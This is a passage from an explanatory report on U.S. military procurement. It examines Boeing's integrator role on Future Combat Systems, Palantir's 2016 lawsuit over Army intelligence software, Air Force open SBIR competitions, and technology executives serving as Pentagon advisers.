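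Joint teams of Army and Boeing staff managed the work. Senior members told RAND that they generally reached agreement. Army co-leaders at lower levels said that Boeing's team leaders could go ahead over their objections, because Boeing controlled the money and the subcontractors. Army officials could take disputes to a higher level, but few did. One who worked on the vehicles described having "zero authority" to challenge the Boeing team leader. Senior managers on both sides wanted a harmonious partnership, and some staff thought this kept bad news from reaching those managers.

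Boeing also helped judge safety. It led the combined test organization jointly with the Army and recommended how many prototypes to build and what type. The Army's independent test command depended on Boeing to plan and conduct enough of the early testing. Some Army testers worried that they could not work independently under this arrangement.

### Fees, costs and oversight

The Army first hired Boeing under an other transaction agreement. Members of Congress objected to using such a flexible agreement for a large and risky program, and the Army completed a switch to a conventional contract in March 2006. One senior program official told RAND that the change took away flexibility managers needed, such as the ability to move a requirement quickly from one subcontractor to another.

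The new contract was worth $17.5 billion, including up to $2.3 billion in fees. Like most research contracts, it required the company's best efforts and paid its costs whether or not the result worked. Counting the earlier agreement, Boeing and SAIC would do about $8.7 billion of the work themselves and could earn $2.7 billion in fees, roughly 30 percent of the value of that work. The GAO cited a Pentagon analysis that found this ratio relatively high for a large development program.

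The timing of the fees also favored Boeing, which could earn more than 80 percent of them by the end of a design review planned for 2011, before the Army had tested the prototypes together. In earlier weapons programs, most cost growth had come after this kind of review. The first large payment under the new contract, about $100 million, depended partly on Boeing updating an analysis of how effective the force would be, but the criteria did not specify what the analysis had to show. Army officials defended early fees as a way to make contractors put enough effort into planning, which some past programs had neglected.

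The Army's estimate of the program's total cost rose from $77.2 billion in 2003 to $119.2 billion in 2005, in constant 2003 dollars. In 2006 the Pentagon's independent cost analysts estimated that it would cost at least $150.5 billion. The Pentagon's leaders let the Army keep using its own lower figure in budget requests, although independent estimates had generally proved more accurate.

A law known as Nunn-McCurdy requires the Pentagon to reassess a program and justify it to Congress when its cost per unit grows too much. The Pentagon avoided this by attributing nearly all of the increase to changes in what the Army was asking for. The same reasoning protected Boeing's fees. When the Army restructured the program in 2004, it took responsibility for the higher cost and longer schedule, judged Boeing against the new plan and paid the full incentive fee at the next evaluation. Officials who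 approve each change jointly with a contractor will find it hard to blame the contractor later. The GAO thought some of the changes in the Army's requests were really corrections to a flawed original strategy.

The Pentagon's leaders were in a position to review the program with more detachment. They had let it begin in 2003, although Pentagon policy required all of its critical technologies to be mature and none of the 49 was. They promised to review it again 18 months later but never did. Congress eventually ordered a formal decision in 2009 on whether to continue. In 2008 the Pentagon's acquisition chief found the fixed fee too high and told the Army to seek different terms for any future contracts.

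### Why the program ended

Defense Secretary Gates acted before that review. In his *SecDef Budget Statement* (2009), he objected that the vehicles relied on better information to make up for thinner armor, and so did not reflect the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also wanted more confidence in the technology before spending an estimated $87 billion on the vehicles, and criticized a "very unattractive fee structure" that gave the government little leverage over costs. The Army was to keep some of the equipment nearest completion, including sensors and small robots, and issue it to existing brigades.

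Immature technology alone would probably have stopped the original plan. The estimated size of the software grew from 33 million lines of code to more than 114 million. The network also depended on two communications programs outside Boeing's control, and both ran late. By 2009 the Army had used about 60 percent of its planned development money and time but had reached only the preliminary design stage, according to the GAO.

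The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also changed what the Army needed. The Army had designed the force mainly to fight conventional armies and assumed the force would do equally well against insurgents. But a network that locates enemy tanks gives much less protection against a bomb buried under a road. The Pentagon had meanwhile spent $25 billion on heavily protected trucks for the wars, and the Army's vehicle plan had no role for them. The Army eventually ordered V-shaped hulls, which deflect blasts from below, but it bypassed the requirements process to do so.

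There is less evidence against Boeing. RAND concluded that Boeing, as integrator, had generally met expectations and that most changes in budget and schedule came from the Army and the rest of the government. The finding is somewhat more credible because RAND was working for the Army, which would have found it easier to blame the contractor. But the program ended before the tests that would have shown whether Boeing's design worked.

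Boeing contributed to the software problems. In March 2008 the GAO examined five major software packages and found that developers had received requirements from Boeing that were late, vague or incomplete. The developers of four packages had to redo work or postpone features. The auditors traced this mainly to the program's pace and to requirements that the Army and Boeing had not yet settled. A normal prime contractor with the same weight limit and schedule would have faced most of the same trouble. The integrator arrangement probably did more harm by delaying the discovery of problems and making them costlier for the Army to act on.

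### Organizational conflicts of interest

The tanker case centered on an official's personal conflict of interest. An *organizational conflict of interest* arises when a company's work for the government could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage in later bids, even if every employee is honest. Lawyers recognize three types, which emerged from decisions in contract disputes, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a commentary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. Future Combat Systems offers an example of each.

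| Type | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A company helps set the terms of a competition that it or an affiliate can enter | Boeing, as integrator, held the competition for the software that displays battlefield information to soldiers, and another Boeing unit won |
| Impaired objectivity | A company evaluates its own work or an affiliate's | Boeing jointly led the testing of systems it had helped to design |
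| Unequal access to information | A company's government work gives it nonpublic information that its rivals lack | Boeing could see confidential data from subcontractors that were also its competitors |

These examples show a risk of bias, but they do not show that Boeing rigged a competition or misreported a test. Officials can deal with that risk by separating the people involved or by barring the company from later work. The 2003 agreement took the first approach, letting Boeing and SAIC compete for subcontracts under safeguards. The 2006 contract took the second, barring both companies from further subcontracts. By then Boeing already had the display software and, with the Army's approval, was writing the program's equivalent of an operating system, which every vehicle and sensor would have to use.

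The Army originally planned to keep its integrator, Boeing, focused on development. It weakened that protection in 2007, when it chose Boeing as prime contractor for the first equipment to go to existing brigades and for early production of the main systems. A company that expects to build a system has more to lose if its own tests go badly.

### The limits Congress set and the rules in 2026

Section 807 of the 2007 defense authorization act, which became law in October 2006 while the program was still running, prohibits a lead systems integrator on a major Pentagon program from having a direct financial interest in developing or building any of the individual systems. The prohibition is still in the U.S. Code. One of its exceptions applies if the defense secretary certifies to the armed services committees that the company won the work in a competition and that the Pentagon took steps to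 prevent a conflict of interest in the selection, according to *209.570-2 Policy* in DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules. Congress banned private companies from the integrator role altogether for the Coast Guard, which had also used one, according to CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on use of lead systems integrators*.

Most contractors are not integrators and come under the general conflict-of-interest rules in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook. Regulators have tried for years to update these rules, and withdrew one proposal in 2021 because it had become dated. After Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022, they published another proposal in the Federal Register (2025) on January 15, 2025. It would have defined the three types of conflict and moved the rules from their current place, among the rules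 on whether a contractor is qualified, to a part of the regulation on improper business practices.

That proposal has not taken effect. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation, and agencies began adopting the new text through temporary "deviations" before the formal rulemaking. The rewrite kept subpart 9.5 with plain-language edits, according to a summary by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The Commerce Department's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) confirms that the new text on improper practices leaves out the 2025 proposal and defers the subject to later policy. Contractors in 2026 therefore face much the same conflict rules as before.

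Other transaction agreements fall outside the regulation. A company working under one is bound by whatever conflict-of-interest clause officials negotiate, as Boeing was in 2003.

### The missing engineers

These rules can remove a company's motive to give bad advice, but they do not help officials recognize bad advice. On Future Combat Systems, the team developing the network had 28 people from Boeing and SAIC for every Army representative. On the vehicle team, where the Army had more expertise, the ratio was about 15 to 1. These figures overstate the Army's presence, because the GAO found that its side included staff from other contractors.

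The skills of the government's staff mattered more than their number. Army officials could tell that a vehicle was too heavy by weighing it, but they needed software and network engineers to judge whether a network would carry enough data to a moving brigade, and the program struggled to recruit them. RAND concluded that the government was not sufficiently capable of validating or challenging Boeing's proposed solutions. Independent review teams did not make up for this. Program officials told RAND that the reviewers too often lacked the necessary expertise or had worked on the program themselves.

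A buyer without its own engineers cannot check its integrator's work, however carefully it writes the contract. Software is even harder to check because much of its behavior can't be seen until the parts run together, and the first major test of the Army's network was not due until 2012. The buyer's position is weaker still if the integrator also owns the code, as the data-analysis firm Palantir does with the software behind Maven, a Pentagon targeting system.

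In the same 2009 statement, Gates proposed replacing 11,000 contractors with 9,000 government acquisition professionals by 2015. RAND reported in 2012 that these professionals were still in short supply. In 2007, the GAO had asked the Pentagon to consider whether its workforce could manage programs of this kind, and the Pentagon agreed. The GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented because the Pentagon had done too little to limit contractors' role in management or to prepare its own officials to manage without them.

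## Palantir's 2016 lawsuit and the Air Force's open competitions

Boeing influenced the Air Force's tanker requirement as its favored supplier, and the Army's Future Combat Systems requirements while helping the Army manage that program. The data-analysis firm Palantir had neither role when it sued the Army in 2016. It argued that the Army was about to pay to develop an intelligence system without checking whether it could buy an existing one, and two courts agreed. In 2018 the Air Force went further and began asking small firms what it should need. These are the best-documented cases of sellers improving how a military chooses what to buy, but there is much weaker evidence that soldiers got better equipment as a result.

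### A system soldiers wanted to replace

The Distributed Common Ground System is a family of military systems for processing and sharing intelligence. The Army intended its version, DCGS-A, to bring sensor data, reports, maps and weather together for analysts. Defense News put the cost of DCGS-A by 2016 at $3 billion over more than a decade, while Defense Daily put it at $6 billion over 15 years.

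The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged the system "not effective, not suitable, and not survivable" after trials in May and June 2012, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*. The Army then removed the part that handled top secret material, fixed the critical security faults and released the rest.

Palantir sold a rival product called Gotham, which lets users search and analyze data from many separate databases. Soldiers, particularly in Afghanistan, repeatedly asked to use it instead of the Army's system, partly because it helped them find links among insurgents and locate roadside bombs. In April 2012 the Army's test command produced an evaluation that favored Palantir. The Army ordered that evaluation destroyed and replaced it with a less favorable one, according to The Washington Times (2012), and a House committee opened an investigation. Inside Defense reported that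 the Army denied trying to block the software and said it was working out how to fit Palantir's product into its own system.

Palantir also had an ally in Representative Duncan Hunter, a California Republican. According to The Washington Times (2013), Hunter tried to limit the program's funding and make the Army consider commercial products, and he accused officials of protecting their own system by making Palantir hard to obtain. The Army also had a stake in the choice, because officials who had spent a decade on DCGS-A had reasons to keep believing in it, much as a company believes in its product.

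### The plan to develop a new version

By 2014 the underlying data architecture was more than ten years old and nearly obsolete, so the Army ended work on the first version early and began planning a second. The Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) describes what followed.

MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, studied the commercial market for the Army and in July 2014 recommended a mixture in which the Army would buy cloud services and a ready-made data platform, then add specialized applications. A year later the Army's own analysts compared commercial software, government-owned software and a mixture of the two, and also preferred the mixture. Intelligence agencies were already using such combinations, and the analysts thought filling the gaps would take only minor development.

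In its first request for information, in August 2014, the Army asked companies about their experience managing similar software projects. Palantir replied to this request and two later ones by urging the Army to look at existing products. Army officials who analyzed the replies to the first request found that Palantir could supply data management and workflow upgrades, and could partly supply two other functions.

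On July 13, 2015, however, an Army market research report concluded that the new version "cannot be procured as a commercial product". The report listed three features as unavailable on the market: data fusion, intelligence support for cyber operations, and an upgrade to the software backbone that connects the services' systems. It gave no analysis to support this. It also treated Palantir's answers as unresponsive because the company had not described relevant development work. Two days later the Army published a draft work statement that called for developing a new data architecture.

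In December 2015 the Army invited bids for a six-year contract. Wilson (2016) reported its value as $206 million in *Palantir Wins Challenge To $206M Army Deal*. One company would design, develop and integrate the whole system, and the Army would reimburse its costs. Palantir had proposed supplying a finished product at a fixed price, and it argued that these terms shut it out.

### The duty to research the market first

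The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 tells agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". A product is commercial if businesses or the public customarily use that type of product for non-governmental purposes and someone has sold, leased or offered it to the public. It can still qualify after minor modifications for a government customer. Congress reasoned that buying proven products could save time and reduce the need for research and testing.

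Before writing new specifications, and again before inviting bids on all but small contracts, officials must research the market. They must then use the results to determine whether any commercial product

- meets the requirement,
- could meet it after modification, or
- could meet it if officials changed the requirement to a reasonable extent.

The last of these possibilities resembles how the Air Force adjusted a requirement to suit the Boeing 767, which had already been designed. The difference is that officials are legally supposed to survey the market first and keep the change reasonable.

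### Why the auditors and the judges disagreed

Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can challenge the terms or result of a competition by filing a *bid protest*. It can file with the GAO, which makes recommendations, or with the Court of Federal Claims, which can issue binding orders. Palantir filed with the GAO first, on the day bids were due in February 2016.

The GAO denied the protest that May. Its decision, *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016), noted that Palantir did not claim to have a product that met all the Army's needs. The company wanted the Army to buy a commercial platform first, then hire others to integrate and extend it. An Army contracting official testified that this would put the government "in the middle", because by choosing the parts it would implicitly guarantee that they worked together. The GAO found it reasonable to make one contractor responsible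 for everything. The Army had made a similar argument when it chose Boeing as the integrator of Future Combat Systems.

Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims on June 30, 2016. The next day, six months after inviting bids, the government issued a document explaining why it considered the system non-commercial. Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir on October 31 and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the 1994 law. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the order in September 2018.

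The GAO and the appeals judges reviewed much the same documents but considered different questions. The GAO asked whether the Army could reasonably conclude that no commercial product did the whole job. The judges asked whether the Army had ever determined that a product could do the job if the product or the requirement were changed, and found no sign that it had. They also found evidence contradicting the Army's position on each of the three supposedly missing features. For example, the Army had described Gotham as an "integrated fusion and analysis platform", and a 2013 MITRE briefing had mentioned Gotham's tools for analyzing cyber events.

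The government argued that the lower court had invented duties, such as a duty to "fully investigate" commercial products. It also cited the Army's 2015 comparison as proof that officials had considered the market. The appeals judges replied that the lower court had only applied the statute, using different words, and that the Army had neither followed the comparison's recommendation nor explained why not.

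The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *Palantir* (2018) that the decision might become one of the decade's most significant procurement precedents. According to Federal News Network, it was the first appellate ruling on a seller's attempt to enforce the preference for commercial products, though the law was 24 years old. Hamish Hume, Palantir's lead lawyer, told Defense News that most contractors dislike suing their customers, and that established ones profit from contracts that reimburse their costs. Hume was speaking for a client, but his explanation is plausible, since only sellers can enforce the preference in court and they have little reason to sue while they do well without it.

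### What the judges left open

The judges found that Gotham might meet some of the Army's needs and that officials had to look into this before ruling it out. They did not find that it was better or cheaper than what the Army planned to develop, and the appeals court stated that the Army did not have to choose Palantir. The law does not require any particular paperwork. An agency complies if it looks carefully at commercial products and then gives good reasons for rejecting them.

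Palantir accused the Army of bias and bad faith, but Judge Horn made no finding of either. According to Hume, the judge said the standard for proving them was extremely high. Congress investigated the alleged suppression of the 2012 evaluation, but the court did not resolve whether it happened.

Neither side had a reason to question whether the Army needed a new version, because the Army wanted to have one developed and Palantir wanted to sell the core of one. Anyone who thought the Army should repair the old system or train its analysts better would have had no contract to lose, and so no right to protest. Bid protests can correct a requirement that excludes a seller, but not a decision to buy something unnecessary.

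The soldiers' requests come closest to independent evidence of need. The court record contained three formal requests from military personnel for Palantir's platform. In one, from February 2015, the requesters wrote that the platform met all of their unit's requirements. Units in the field know what slows them down, but they were comparing Gotham with a system that had failed its trials, and they did not have to consider how Gotham would connect to everyone else's data.

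### What the Army bought afterward

The Army abandoned its single development contract for a series of smaller purchases called "capability drops". The lawsuit was one cause, and the 2017 defense authorization act was another. The act required the Army to stop developing its own data software if a commercial product would do the job, according to Defense Daily's *NDAA Would Force Army To Buy Commercial Data Management Software*. DOT&E later described the purchases as a way of complying with the act. It is hard to know how much each contributed, because Congress and the court pressed for the same thing within weeks of each other.

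In March 2018 the Army chose Palantir and the defense contractor Raytheon to compete for the first purchase, a set of commercial hardware and software for intelligence analysts in battalions. The contract had a ceiling of $876 million over ten years, according to C4ISRNET (2018). This time soldiers tried both products before the Army picked one. Testers collected performance data that August and watched operational units use both systems at Fort Bliss, Texas, in October and November.

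Palantir won in March 2019. Industry experts told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the government had never before chosen a Silicon Valley software company, rather than a traditional contractor, to lead a program of record. Palantir has since grown into a much larger military supplier, notably through the Maven targeting system.

DOT&E reported that soldiers found the software useful and easy to use. Ease of use mattered because, according to Defense News (2019), when a general asked one user of the old system how to improve it, the user replied, "Make it easier to use." The data from the first phase of the trials were inadequate for comparing the two products, but testers thought other events made up for this. The Army also fixed the security weaknesses that testers had found in Palantir's version. This trial is the best evidence of improvement after the lawsuit, because the Army had replaced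 an unexplained conclusion about the market with a competition that its soldiers helped to judge.

The second purchase was for a central store of intelligence data with tools for analyzing it, which was closer to what the Army had originally wanted to develop. Six companies bid. In February 2020 the Army chose Palantir and the British contractor BAE Systems to compete for orders worth up to $823 million over seven years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, BAE Share $823M Contract Award with Army*. After further tests it selected Palantir. Nextgov's *The U.S. Army Is testing a data platform just for intelligence officers* (2022) reported that the product later took the name Army Intelligence Data Platform.

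Palantir had told the Army in 2015 that the Army did not need to build a data platform "as it can buy it today". After the award, the program office could not satisfactorily demonstrate that the system took in, standardized and linked intelligence data. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the Army had reduced a field test planned for June 2021 to a laboratory test with a small data sample, partly because the system was immature. A user assessment in the fall of 2022 could not establish whether analysts were getting accurate and complete intelligence.

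DOT&E said in its report for fiscal year 2023 that the Army had still not run an adequate operational test, except of the cloud system's defenses against cyberattack. The Army had nevertheless made the system available to users without formally fielding it. The testers saw signs that the analytical tools could work well if the underlying data were good enough.

The Army shared the blame with Palantir. It had moved the system to a different cloud service, managed its own data poorly and lacked the automated software-testing tools that DOT&E had been urging it to acquire since 2014. Buying an existing product had spared the Army some development, but it still had to connect that product to hundreds of data sources. The GAO had thought it reasonable for the Army to worry about this kind of work.

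### Letting firms propose the need

Palantir disputed how the Army should meet a need the Army had defined. The Air Force's open competitions let companies suggest both the need and how to meet it.

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which Congress authorized in 1982, pays small firms to develop technology for federal agencies. In the Air Force's conventional competitions, officials describe a narrow problem, such as the need for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft, and firms propose solutions. Officials worried that the program kept funding the same firms, known as "SBIR mills", whose research seldom reached the forces. They were also concerned about the large contractors. In 1976 those companies produced about 15 percent more innovation than similar firms outside defense, measured by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them.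 By 2019 they produced 15 to 40 percent less, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

In May 2018 the Air Force began running "open topics" alongside its conventional competitions. Open topics specified no technology, so a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might use, often a product it was already developing for civilian customers. Winners received about $50,000 and three months to write a paper on whether the idea was feasible and look for a part of the Air Force that might buy it. Winners of conventional competitions received about $150,000 and nine months. Winners of either kind could apply for a larger award to build a prototype.

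### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that narrowly won Air Force competitions with firms that narrowly lost. Comparing all winners with all losers would prove little about the effect of winning, since evaluators presumably choose the more promising firms.

Three government evaluators scored each proposal independently. The Air Force added up the scores, ranked the proposals and funded as many as the budget allowed. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser were therefore probably much alike apart from the award, so a sudden jump in later success between them is good evidence of the award's effect. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, fails if evaluators can raise a favorite's score to put it above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no bunching of firms just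 above the cutoff, and no single evaluator controlled the total score.

Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. They followed the firms until January 2023. The table shows by how many percentage points an award changed a firm's chance of each outcome.

| Outcome after the competition | Average for all firms in the sample | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
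|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract above $50,000, outside the small-business program | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 (not statistically significant) |
| At least one patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 (weakly significant) |
| More than one further small-business award | 3.1% | −0.7 (in effect none) | +9.3 (weakly significant) |

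Open awards helped firms win ordinary military contracts, raise private money and obtain patents. Conventional awards only helped them win more awards from the same program, as officials had feared.

The exact sizes are uncertain. Howell and colleagues advise caution about the contract estimate because its margin of error is wide. That estimate falls to about 7 points when they include all 21,365 proposals since 2003 and adjust for each firm's age, size and technology. In a 2022 draft, they estimated the effects at 7.5 points for contracts and 5.2 for venture capital. The difference between open and conventional awards remained in most of their checks.

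Open topics attracted more firms from places such as Silicon Valley and fewer that already had Pentagon contracts, which alone could have explained the results. The researchers therefore looked at 507 firms that had applied to conventional competitions and later to open ones. Among them, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and lost statistical significance after adjustments, so attracting investors probably depends partly on which firms apply. Within the conventional program, winners of the more loosely worded topics also did better on patents than winners of the narrow ones.

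Of the four authors, Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid special employee of the Pentagon for the research. Evaluators scored the proposals before anyone knew how the firms would fare, which limits how much these ties to the buyer could affect the results.

### What a later contract can show

Howell and colleagues treat a later Pentagon contract as a sign that the military has adopted a firm's technology, because work funded by the program cannot enter service without one. Such a contract is also some evidence of need, since an official outside the program decided to spend money on the firm, and about half of the later contracts came from services other than the Air Force. The researchers' explanation is that firms brought the Pentagon useful technologies it had not known about, which would be a clear case of sellers supplying information.

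But the contract may not be for the technology in the proposal, because the data link awards to firms, not products. Aevum, a company that designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. A three-month feasibility paper is unlikely to have produced a launch contract so quickly, and Aevum and the Air Force may already have been talking. Open awards also pay firms to find a customer inside the Air Force, and a firm that knows whom to contact will sell more whether or not its product fills an important gap.

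Venture capital is weaker evidence of need, because investors are betting on future revenue. The researchers suggest that open winners raised money more easily because they could show investors that a large military customer was interested. If so, private investment partly reflects the Air Force's judgment and is not an independent check on it. A patent indicates that an invention is new but does not show whether a squadron needs it.

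The poor results of conventional awards also do not show that the Air Force chose the wrong problems. A better aircraft coating may be worth having even if it attracts no investors and leads to no patents. If the firm that developed it sold it to a large aircraft manufacturer as a subcontractor, the sale would probably not appear in the contract data, which record only the companies the government pays directly.

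Anduril, the autonomous weapons company, is the best-known company to come through the open program. Its first US government contract was an open award in 2019, and it had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. In 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force planned to give open topics 80 percent of the program's budget, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon that runs such a program to hold at least one open competition a year.

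To find out whether open topics identify real needs, researchers would have to track whether soldiers in units kept using particular products and what those products replaced. Howell and colleagues could not even match most contracts to the original proposals, because summaries of what the military had bought were not available.

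## Company executives as Pentagon advisers, 2018–2026

In 2016 Palantir had to sue the Army to make it consider the company's software. In 2025 the Army made Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve so that he could advise its leaders. Governments have always asked industry for advice, but the role of executives has changed. In 2018 Congress put technology executives on a temporary commission, which a court later required to meet in public. By 2026 the Pentagon was placing executives alongside its own staff, where few of the same openness rules apply.

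It is easy to show that an adviser had access to officials but much harder to show that the advice changed a decision. The best evidence is a law, policy or purchase traceable to a recommendation. A financial stake gives an adviser a reason to tilt the advice, and an old friendship with the buyer can make even a fair decision look unfair, but neither proves that anyone acted unfairly.

### The rules for outside advice

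Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that industry groups were advising agencies in private. The act covers groups that include outsiders and that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice. The agency must write a charter for the group and choose members whose points of view are fairly balanced. It must also announce meetings in advance, open them to the public unless a legal exception such as secrecy applies, and let the public read the group's papers.

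The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, or officials who consult outsiders one at a time. An agency that brings executives onto its staff can therefore get much the same advice without holding a public meeting.

Conflict-of-interest law covers the advisers' own finances. Most outside members of advisory committees count as "special government employees", people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. They usually list their investments on confidential forms that ethics officials read but the public can't see. They are also subject to Section 208 of the criminal code, the law on personal conflicts that applied to Darleen Druyun's job talks with Boeing. But it covers only "particular matters", such as a contract, not broad policy that affects many different interests. A committee member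 who owns shares in a drone company can't advise on that company's contract, but can usually argue that the country needs to spend more on new technology.

### The AI commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense authorization act of August 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI to meet its national security and defense needs. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The chief executive of Oracle and the head of Amazon's cloud business also served, as did senior AI specialists from Microsoft and Google.

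In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that rivals would not honor one and that such weapons could be lawful if engineers designed and tested them properly and a human authorized their use. The commissioners were therefore judging both whether the military needed AI and whether it could use AI safely, though only in general terms.

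More than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021 with support from both parties, according to Toh and Ayoub. No other group of industry advisers in this period has a comparable record. It is unclear how many of those provisions Congress would have passed anyway, since lawmakers had set up the commission because they already wanted to do more about AI. It is also unclear how far the recommendations reflected Schmidt's views rather than those of the academics and former officials who sat with him.

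CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no sign that he had broken any rule. He could invest in the industry while recommending public money for it because his advice was broad and the rules did not require him to disclose his investments publicly.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A senior employee of each company had served on the commission, but these were also the largest American cloud companies and would have been the most likely winners even without it.

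The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked for the commission's records and sued in September 2019. The government argued that the commission was not an agency and so was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December that it was an agency. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both, so it had to open its meetings and publish its papers. It held public meetings from that summer on.

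By the time the court ruled, the commission had already met in private for more than a year and sent Congress its first recommendations. A rule requiring open advice works best while the advice is still being developed, but legislators may already have a draft by the time a court enforces the rule. The public could still read hundreds of pages of the commission's reasoning and argue with it.

The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that continues the commission's work and holds an annual exposition where AI companies meet officials. At the 2025 event, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll asked companies to "become rich off selling to the United States Army", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*. He also said the Army had been a bad customer and would have to earn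 companies' business.

### The Defense Innovation Board

Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring technology companies' practices to the Pentagon, and Schmidt chaired it until 2020. Unlike the commission, it was a standing body that advised the defense secretary directly, and the Pentagon ran it from the start as an advisory committee under the 1972 act.

The board's most lasting work was a study of how the Pentagon buys software, which Congress requested and the board published in 2019. The study recommended a separate route for software purchases. Congress ordered one later that year, and the Pentagon opened it in 2020 as the software pathway, which Lugo and Davis tested with two imaginary programs. The board also wrote principles for the ethical use of AI, which the Pentagon adopted with some changes in February 2020.

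Board members could also notice problems that officials had stopped seeing. On a visit to an air operations center in Qatar, they found staff planning aerial refueling by hand on a whiteboard. A small Pentagon team then had software written for the job within months. The problem was obvious from the whiteboard, so the observation was useful regardless of Schmidt's investments.

The Defense Innovation Board lost its independence from politics well before its 2026 merger. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended it in early 2021 along with the Pentagon's other advisory boards, and later revived it under Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the advisory boards in 2025. Early in 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board, which had doubted the need for 100 new tankers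 in 2004, to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives into a new Reserve unit, Detachment 201, also known as the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Sankar, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they would serve part time as senior advisers on specific projects and keep their civilian careers.

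Three more joined on June 10, 2026: Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. All seven entered as lieutenant colonels, a rank career officers usually need more than ten years to reach. They must serve at least 112 hours a year and may work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

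The Army needed people with software skills, as it had found on Future Combat Systems. A general who can ask an experienced software engineer whether a contractor's design makes sense is harder to mislead. The weakness is in the choice of engineers, because an executive of a company that sells to the Army is well placed to spot a competitor's bad idea but has less reason to point out that the Army could do without a whole class of product.

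At the launch, Army spokesman Col. Dave Butler said the executives would deal with "broader" topics, such as recruiting and training people with technical skills, and were not expected to focus on programs of record or big purchases. He also said there would be firewalls between the Army and their companies, Breaking Defense reported in *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’*. Butler added that the country had often called on outside talent in wartime, and that the Army was now doing so before a war.

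A year later, the first group's work sounded closer to what companies sell. The group had influenced analysis of data on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own arms factories, and basic strategies for autonomous systems and for defense against drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). These are not contracts, so the Army may technically have kept Butler's assurance, but a strategy for autonomous systems is an early step toward a requirement for them.

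In its statement, the Army officially acknowledged that the four had influence, but it did not say what they recommended, which of them made recommendations, or what it would otherwise have done. The public can't read minutes to find out, as it eventually could with the AI commission, because a unit of Reserve officers probably comes under the 1972 act's exception for federal employees.

### What the Army says about recusal

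The Army told Business Insider that members of the detachment must recuse themselves from any matter affecting members' financial interests. Under what it called a "multi-layered ethics framework", members disclose their finances and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each assignment. But Military.com had reported in June 2025 that the first four members would not have to withdraw from all of the Pentagon's business dealings. The Next Web cites both reports.

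Both statements can be true, because a member may have to leave a discussion of a contract with his own company and still be free to take part in other Pentagon business. How much this recusal protects the Army depends on which matters its lawyers count as affecting a company's finances. If they count only contracts and bids, an adviser can stay out of those and still help describe the problem that a contract will solve. In the hypothetical case of the two-kilogram drone limit, the officer likewise never discussed a contract with the seller.

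Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million. Palantir sells software that manufacturers and the military use to track production, and the Army lists munitions supply-chain analysis among the subjects his group influenced. This gives him a large opportunity to benefit financially from the group's advice. It is not known whether he worked on that subject or stood aside, and the Army has not said. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, has asked the Pentagon's Inspector General to investigate whether the appointments break conflict-of-interest law.

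### Michael Obadal's promise

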